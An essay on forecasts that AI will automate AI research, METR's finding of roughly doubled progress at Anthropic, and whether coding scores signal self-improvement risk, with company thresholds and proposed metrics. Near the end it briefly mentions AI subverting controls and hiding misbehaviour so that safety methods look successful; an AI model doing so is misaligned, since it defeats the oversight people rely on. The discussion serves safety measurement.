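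Whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips also depends on research judgment. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software makes further improvement 2^β times harder and makes AI's research judgment 2^m times better. If m is greater than β, each doubling comes faster than the last, even with no further improvement in coding. This happened in 38% of simulations with the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, preferred in December 2025. Improvements in coding mattered less as compute for experiments became scarcer.

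The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The old model's median dates for a superhuman coder were in 2027 and 2028, while the new one gave 2032. Most of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The group said these revisions had changed its views more than new evidence had. In effect, it had accepted much of Newman's point about partial automation.

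METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model that doesn't require the most disputed steps, full coding automation and superhuman taste. It assumes that compute and algorithms continue to improve at their current rates. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Under these assumptions, very large changes take longer but don't require AI to become a perfect coder first.

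### Forecasts that moved towards 2027

During 2026, the group moved its forecast dates for an Automated Coder earlier. By then it defined this milestone as the point when a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
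| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from coding tests. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a person would take. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that recent models had kept to a fast trend, and that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time to four months. He also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

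By August the group wanted a measure closer to real work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until automation = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates imply 4.25 doublings, which would take about 21 months and end in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027. The current uplift matters less, because lowering it from 2 to 1.5 adds only one doubling. But the doubling time came largely from surveys of Anthropic employees, adjusted by judgment, and small changes in how staff answer could alter it considerably.

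METR's findings at Anthropic then changed the forecast much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The acceleration also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

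All six forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They used several methods:

| What the forecasters used | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
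| Staff estimates of labour uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The uplift gained with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

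The last method ran the existing model many times and discarded every simulation in which AI's effect in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already matched the median researcher's taste in September. Selecting simulations with fast progress had, in effect, selected those in which AI had good judgment. When the forecasters also required AI to have had only a small effect in May, the dates moved later, because AI's effect had usually been growing more slowly in the simulations that met both requirements.

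Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they reached no strong conclusion about why their earlier model had been wrong. This matters for their new dates, which rely on much of the same model. The correction it needs depends on whether the old version underestimated how much nearly complete coding automation helps or underestimated AI's research taste.

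### Other explanations for the same acceleration

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies the argument about Anthropic's growing experiment compute to the update. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. If extra compute explains part of the 1.7 speedup, a simulation chosen to match that figure would include too much AI labour or judgment.

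Tadepalli also tests whether researchers would behave as if AI had made them several times faster. Using the same exponents, a team that would give up a share g of its experiment compute to keep its AI has an uplift of:

uplift = (1 − g)^(−0.45/0.55)

A sevenfold uplift implies giving up 91% of the compute. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 30%, which implies an uplift of about 1.3. That figure excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, because the question compared the newest AI with that older model. It also comes from a different company than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but it is still far lower.

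Another explanation is a change in training methods. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the faster pace might continue without accelerating further. METR, which saw private evidence, still attributed most of the speedup to AI.

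Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. So people who read the November evidence differently can still expect very fast progress.

### Eighteen forecasters and a threefold acceleration

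These forecasts come from a few people who share many assumptions. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader pilot study, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The participants were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on other kinds of questions.

They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute grows fourfold if a later model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute to reach the same performance.

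The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after a model's main training.

The forecasters then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so both groups still thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was unlikely. If they had believed that skilled research labour was the only important limit, their answers should have been much higher. The short time left before 2029 could also explain some of their caution.

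Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks lasting about a day, hardly changed the forecasts. Many participants expected AI to reach such scores anyway. One said the test did not capture novelty and open-ended planning well, and another said companies would end up training for it even if they did not mean to. The experts in the study thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

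The two groups disagreed more about the consequences. Superforecasters gave each extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, less than a 0.5% chance, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. Someone could accept these obstacles to AI's effect on the world and still expect very fast AI research. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

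### The case for slower progress

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, expects rapid progress but no runaway explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Each improvement takes more resources than the last, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. This argument would hold even if AI did all the research.

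The size of the shortfall is open to dispute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the feedback is 5% to 9% for each point of capability, which is 1.7 to 3 times less than the 15% needed. That shortfall is much smaller than Naam's. Naam also wrote before METR published its findings at Anthropic, and argued partly that nobody was seeing signs of runaway acceleration. A doubled pace is well short of a runaway, but it weakens that argument.

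Naam (2026) makes a second argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing the coding tests themselves with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best models on 1 September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam estimates about 12 minutes from OpenAI's records, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes from Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

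Real work comes with vague instructions and unstated requirements, while benchmark tasks need a clear result that a program can check. Part of the gap may come from people giving better models harder work, which would hide some of their improvement. Naam also considers that some tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. But the comparison is a serious problem for forecasts that use METR's time horizons to predict when coding will be automated. It is less of a problem for the November update, which mostly starts from measured progress. An agent that fails at one in five 12-minute tasks can still save a lot of time if a person can quickly spot the failures.

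In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take automated AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and on open-ended ones, and they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. METR's finding of roughly doubled progress concerned well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with their view. If the gap persists, AI could become very good at improving whatever a company can measure, but people would still have to decide what is worth measuring.

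In a November 2026 debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040, more than a decade after the dates the AI Futures Project now expects. Still, 20% within about two years is a high probability for such an event, so some sceptics of the fastest forecasts also see a near-term risk.

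### What earlier forecasts got wrong

The record does not strongly support either side. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of their scenario had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August 2026 their estimate was 70% to 90%.

On SWE-bench Verified, one of the measures where progress fell short, *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Faulty problems in the test may explain part of the gap. Progress on coding time horizons was about two thirds of the pace shown in the group's first published graph, which contained an error, but slightly ahead of a typical run of the actual model.

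AI's effect on research was also behind schedule at the end of 2025, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the effect's starting level. Less than a year later, the group calculated that the effect was five months ahead of schedule, which a forecaster would have missed by extrapolating from the 2025 shortfall.

Forecasts for 2026 were often too low. In January, Cotra's median guess was that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within weeks Opus 4.6 was completing tasks of about 12 hours at that rate, though the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that long.

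Greenblatt expected AI to speed up overall progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's guess about AI's share is right, the true figure was about 1.67. If Tadepalli's division between AI labour and chips is closer to the truth, AI labour contributed about 1.33, and Greenblatt was nearly right. We can't judge the forecast without knowing what caused the acceleration. Greenblatt had also expected AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but raised that forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, partly because better scaffolding was making models more useful on very large tasks.

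Underestimation was common outside this small group too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months mostly took between six and 18 months. The superforecasters' 8% in the pilot study therefore deserves somewhat less weight, although predicting AI's abilities is a different skill from predicting how much those abilities speed up research.

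### Assumptions that come back as results

A forecast can add something that interviews and productivity figures can't, because its numbers have to be consistent with each other. Someone who believes that AI has made researchers twelve times as productive but that progress has only doubled must also accept a fairly strong limit from compute or from ideas getting harder to find. The AI Futures Model gave a probability of less than 4% to what METR then appeared to find. This clear failure was useful because it showed that some assumption in the model needs to change.

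But a model's results aren't evidence for its assumptions. The claim that judgment overtakes coding as a driver of progress depends on a formula in which taste multiplies everything and a shortage of chips soon limits what more code can achieve. The available data also rule out little, since the upper limit on what unlimited coding could achieve is 201-fold.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the dates in the November update are in 2027, but several methods rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's reading of them. If AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic turns out to be a third smaller than estimated, the dates from those methods will all move later.

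Some of the forecasts can soon be checked. The filtered model gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, and a company that had one should not need human judgment to choose its experiments. According to METR, Anthropic still relied on people for this in October 2026.

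## Whether coding ability is a good indicator of self-improvement risk

Evaluators like coding scores because they are cheap, precise and available for every new model. The case against making them the main indicator of self-improvement risk is a short argument:

1. AI research speeds up dangerously only if AI relieves whatever limits that research most.
2. Writing code does not limit research most, or no longer does.
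3. Coding scores are therefore a poor guide to the danger.

Both premises are partly right, but they aren't enough to support the conclusion, because a score can be a useful sign of something it doesn't cause.

### Faster research without relieving the bottleneck

The first premise is too strong. Unless labour and compute are very poor substitutes for each other, a huge increase in a plentiful input can do more than a small increase in the scarce one. In Greenblatt's model, for example, research speeds up more from an eightfold increase in code than from a doubling of experiment compute.

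The argument also leaves out oversight, and the risk grows when oversight gets worse as well as when research speeds up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

Making code easier to produce can widen that gap even if research produces nothing new. Suppose engineers merge eight times as much code with the same number of reviewers. Unless AI helps with the reviewing, each line gets an eighth of the attention it used to. Researchers who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. On the other hand, agents leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and they may eventually make fewer errors than people. A coding score doesn't show which effect is larger, but agents have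 to be good at coding before a company gives them enough work for this to matter.

### "Never the bottleneck" and "no longer the bottleneck"

If code never limited research much, coding scores were always a poor guide to self-improvement. If code seriously limited research until about 2025, the scores were a reasonable guide to one particular acceleration in research and lost most of their value once it had happened.

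Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that coding used to limit research, at least for small experiments. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people once skipped certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, which points to a shortage of people, but not specifically coders. At Google DeepMind, where models kept improving at the old pace, coding may never have been the main limit.

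In 2024, a lack of coding ability probably held back a good deal of research, so coding scores were useful to evaluators. They are less useful now because Anthropic already has plenty of coding ability.

### Coding and judgment may rise together

Coding scores could still indicate self-improvement risk if the models that code best are also best at choosing experiments. So far, the two abilities have improved together. In *TasteVal*, newer models chose experiments much better than older ones. Chan and colleagues also cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

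The fact that coding scores and research judgment have risen together is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost every ability of language models has improved since 2023. Scores on any test that was hard enough would have risen too. An indicator also has to keep working when a company trains heavily for what it measures, and coding is unusually easy to train for because a program can check the result within minutes. Choosing good experiments is harder to train for, since the results may take weeks and it's often unclear how much they depended on the choice. A company could therefore raise its models' coding scores a lot without improving their research judgment much.

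### Good code can save chips

The objection about compute is harder to answer because better code can increase effective compute, the input that is supposed to matter more. Suppose bugs waste a fifth of a company's experiment compute. An agent that removed all of them would give the company 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many useful runs. If the agent also rewrote the training code to get 1.4 times as much work out of each chip, effective experiment compute would rise to 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75 times its original level. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about 1.3 times as fast with the same chips.

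Savings like these run out, since an agent can't remove more bugs than there are or use more than a chip's full capacity. But in the year they are made, the savings can still be worth as much as a very large order of chips.

SWE-bench Verified measures little of this, because its problems come from ordinary Python projects. In September, METR (2026) used a more relevant test in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A model that does well on this test can get the same result from less chip time, which is valuable to a company that is short of chips. So the objection is a good reason to watch certain coding tests, but it doesn't show that coding scores in general are a good indicator of self-improvement risk.

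### Scarce chips are not a safeguard

Even if the argument against coding scores is right, a compute limit does not show that self-improvement is safe, because the limit may be far above the present speed of research. Even the ceiling of about six times the normal speed, which Davidson considered implausibly low, would allow six years of normal algorithmic progress in one year.

Much smaller speedups could cause trouble. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the model that needs it is three years away at the current pace of progress. If the pace doubles, the model arrives after 18 months, just as the safeguard is ready. If the pace triples, the model arrives after 12 months, and the company has to either wait six months or go without the safeguard for that time.

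The shortage may also ease, because companies keep buying chips and can move them from serving customers to research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't check it.

Scarce compute strengthens the case for regulating research compute, as Tadepalli argues. A company can end an ordinary shortage by buying more compute, but a legal limit would prevent that.

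### Ruling danger out, giving warning and measuring speed

A coding score might help an evaluator rule out danger, give early warning of it, or measure how much research has already sped up. The evidence differs for each use.

A low score on coding tests used to be good evidence of safety, because a model that couldn't write working programs couldn't do AI research by itself or save researchers much time. The exception would be a model with superb judgment and poor coding skills, but nobody has reported one. All the leading models now score highly on the standard tests, and a high score is compatible with either high or low risk. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction now that its best tests had become too easy for its models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities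 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

How much warning a score gives depends on how often models reach it without speeding up research. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score if research will speed up) / P(score if it won't)

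Suppose an evaluator in 2024 thought a new model had a 10% chance of greatly speeding up research, or odds of 1 to 9. If 80% of the models that would do so scored above some level on a coding test, and only 20% of the others did, a score above that level would multiply the odds by 4, raising the chance to about 31%. Once almost every new model passes that level, the two percentages are nearly equal, and passing it barely changes the evaluator's estimate.

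The evidence so far only weakly supports using coding ability as an early warning of faster AI progress. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported that AI wrote at least three quarters of their code, but progress roughly doubled at Anthropic and didn't change at Google DeepMind. Improvements take months to reach finished models, so Google DeepMind's pace may yet rise, and two companies are too few to tell how reliable the warning is. Nobody knows how far ahead of an acceleration the warning would come. The AI Futures Project used coding measures in its August forecast, yet METR's findings at Anthropic still surprised it three months later. Even so, a jump on a hard coding test is a good reason for evaluators to look more closely at the company's research.

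Coding scores can't measure how much AI speeds up research. Even the amount of code a company produces, which is closer to research than a test score, doesn't determine the speedup. In economic models, eight times as much code could make research anywhere from 1.06 to 2.3 times as fast, depending on how useful the extra code is, how much AI helps with other work and how tightly compute limits progress. That range runs from a speedup that would be hard to notice to one that would be among the most important facts about the company.

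A model's coding score can rise without speeding up AI research. A hypothetical company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and 400 are ready to run. About 5% of experiments produce an improvement. The company's new model scores 90% on a difficult coding test, up from 60%, and its researchers now spend half as long on code. The queue grows, but the company still runs 100 experiments a month and finds about five improvements. An evaluator who treats the higher score as self-improvement raises a false alarm.

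The company's next model scores 91%, and nobody pays much attention. But this model is much better at predicting which experiments will work, so 15 of the 100 now produce an improvement of the usual size. Algorithms improve three times as fast with the same chips and number of experiments. The evaluator misses this speedup because the test measures an ability the company already had in abundance.

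### Thresholds based on the pace of progress

AI companies have been moving their official thresholds away from programming tasks. Software tasks were an important part of one risk level in the 2024 version of OpenAI's rules. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, with one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and another for AI that could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which combines growth in compute with better algorithms.

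Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since July 2026 doesn't mention coding. The company reaches the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

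Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as at least a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be at least twice both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

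In the policy's example of doubling, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for growth by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve by a factor of 81/3 = 27, or three normal years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). The hypothetical company whose model picked better experiments would meet this requirement exactly, even though the model's coding score rose by only one point.

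A big advantage of this definition is that it covers faster progress whether AI achieved it through code, judgment or better use of chips. The policy also distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling progress, which people often confuse. The main disadvantage is that a change of pace takes months to establish. Anthropic partly deals with this by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

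The doubled pace is also hard to measure without benchmarks. METR's main estimate for Anthropic used an index that combines scores on many tests, most of which have clear answers. A threshold for overall progress therefore has some of the same problems as the scores it was meant to replace, although an index is harder to distort than any one test.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds partly by the labour a model provides and partly by the pace of progress. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "high" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. An excellent coding agent could arguably do that even at a company where a shortage of chips was holding up research, so this level should give earlier warnings and more false alarms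 than Anthropic's. The "critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By then the company would be progressing far faster than the pace set by Anthropic's threshold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for AI whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. Another level covers AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. "Substantially" leaves the company more room for interpretation than a numerical threshold, such as a factor of two, would.

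### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra quotes the filing and argues, based on METR's assessment and the wording of the policy, that the company has already met the threshold.

Cotra makes a stronger case about the cause of the acceleration than about its size. Under the policy, automation only has to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR thinks AI causes about 80% of it. Even if Tadepalli is right to attribute much of that to additional experiment compute, AI labour would still account for 44%, which is probably substantial, although the policy lists compute among the other possible causes.

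The size of the speedup is less certain. METR's main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other analyses went as low as 1.1. The policy also requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier period, and METR's baseline may have been unusually slow. But an expected doubling counts under the policy, so a company that considers 1.9 a good estimate and sees the pace still rising can't wait for certainty. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for applying the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to tell exactly how much.

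METR's review of the August risk report, published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. Anthropic's private estimate was just below the factor of two, but the measurements are too rough for anyone to judge whether to worry from the difference between 1.9 and 2.1.

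The timing is a bigger concern than the exact number. METR published its view 16 weeks after 15 July. If the pace of progress had doubled, those 16 weeks contained more than seven months of progress at the old pace, and Anthropic was already using newer models. When METR evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether research at Anthropic had already accelerated dramatically while the company was developing the model, and whether using the model would now cause a dramatic acceleration. METR had ten working days of access for its tests, and it did not set out to check whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds.

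Anthropic can continue development after crossing the threshold. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends that all frontier developers go further and make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor their own employees could use the models to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to this alone. Its promise to delay development until it can make such an argument applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

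The policy suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. Coding tests could be useful for these thresholds, because a false alarm does much less harm if it leads to an extra investigation than if it halts development.

### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues propose metrics for how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing and whether oversight is keeping up. Many of these metrics would also help locate the bottleneck, though each could mislead.

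| Metric | What it could reveal about the bottleneck | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research tasks | Which kinds of work AI still can't do | The tasks are usually shorter and clearer than real projects |
| Trials comparing people and AI | Where people are still better or faster | A trial may leave out the work that AI has changed most |
| Staff surveys | Where people think AI saves them time | People misjudge their own gains |
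| Researchers' use of time | Whether coding, planning or review takes up the day | Long hours on a task don't prove that speeding it up would help most |
| Distribution of compute | Whether experiments are short of chips | Large training runs are partly experiments |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is going to chips or to people | The share can rise for opposite reasons |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company still needs more people | AI can make each new researcher more valuable, so hiring may rise with automation |
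| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI is taking over research judgment | Someone who approves every suggestion still counts as making the decision |
| Reviews of past oversight | Whether checking can keep up with AI's output | Errors that nobody found don't appear |
| Lists of AI permissions | Whether waiting for human approval slows the work | AI may not use all its permissions |
| Incidents of AI subverting controls | Little about speed, but a good deal about whether oversight is failing | Few incidents could mean that AI hides them well |

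Capital's share of spending is an ambiguous metric, because it can rise when AI replaces researchers or when a company relieves a shortage of compute. Suppose a company spends $100 million on researchers and $200 million on research compute, so capital's share is 67%. If AI agents take over a quarter of the researchers' work and the company spends the saved $25 million on chips to run them, the share rises to 75%. The share would also rise to 75% if the company kept all its researchers and bought another $100 million worth of chips for experiments. To distinguish the two cases, the company would have to report the compute for agents separately from the compute for experiments.

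Some metrics are more informative in pairs. If a company's researchers spend much less time coding while the share of compute for experiments keeps rising, chips have probably become a tighter limit than coding. If coding time falls and chips stand idle, the company is more likely to be short of good ideas or of people to check results. Chan and colleagues give a safety example in which AI takes on more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work. Together, these trends suggest that a company is handing over decisions faster than it should, though neither is necessarily alarming by itself.

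Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Of their proposals, this is the most closely tied to self-improvement risk, because the danger is that safeguards fall behind capabilities. A company would be in a better position if AI doubled the pace of both than if it made capabilities research 50% faster and barely sped up safety research. Progress in safety is harder to measure, though, partly because a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful.

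Companies are unlikely to publish all of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it confidentially, including the distribution of compute, AI use in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI subverted controls. Governments might then release totals for the whole industry. Totals protect trade secrets, but they could hide what is happening at the company that matters most. If one company's pace has doubled and another's hasn't changed, for example, the average shows only a 50% increase.

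### Sixty tasks on a scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes a more detailed approach, listing more than 60 tasks at frontier AI companies in six categories that follow the research cycle. O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Epoch AI wrote its own list because O*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too general. The entry's first task, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

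The operations category, for example, has separate parts for monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to customers. Epoch AI divided a task further if AI seemed likely to automate some parts much earlier than others. It was especially careful with tasks that need research judgment, such as deciding whether to use a training method at a larger scale.

Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it:

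| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient, but the work stays the same |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises |
| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

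A list like this would show whether a rise in a coding score reflects progress across research or in only a few kinds of work. If the score for writing experiment code rose from 3 to 5 while the score for choosing the next experiment stayed at 2, judgment would be a likely bottleneck. Companies could also sort records of their AI use by task, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

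The average rating would be much less useful. If AI fully automated 57 of 60 tasks and the other three were rated 1, the average would be (57 × 5 + 3 × 1)/60 = 4.8, which looks like nearly complete automation. But if those three included deciding which experiments deserve the most compute, people would still control the step on which the rest depends. A company where every task was rated 4 would have a lower average but might be closer to running research without people. Extrapolating the average towards 5 would therefore be little help in predicting when an acceleration might start.

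Waiting for chips isn't a task either, so it isn't on the list. A company could get the highest rating for every task and still have thousands of experiments waiting to run. The list can help evaluators tell whether people's work or judgment is the limit, but they would need to know how compute is distributed and how long the queue is to tell whether chips are the limit.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects to add tasks it missed. Some tasks may also disappear, since AI systems that share information in other ways may not need to write one another memos. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extended a similar trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. That forecast assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Epoch AI also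 warns that future AI may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of current human tasks would miss.
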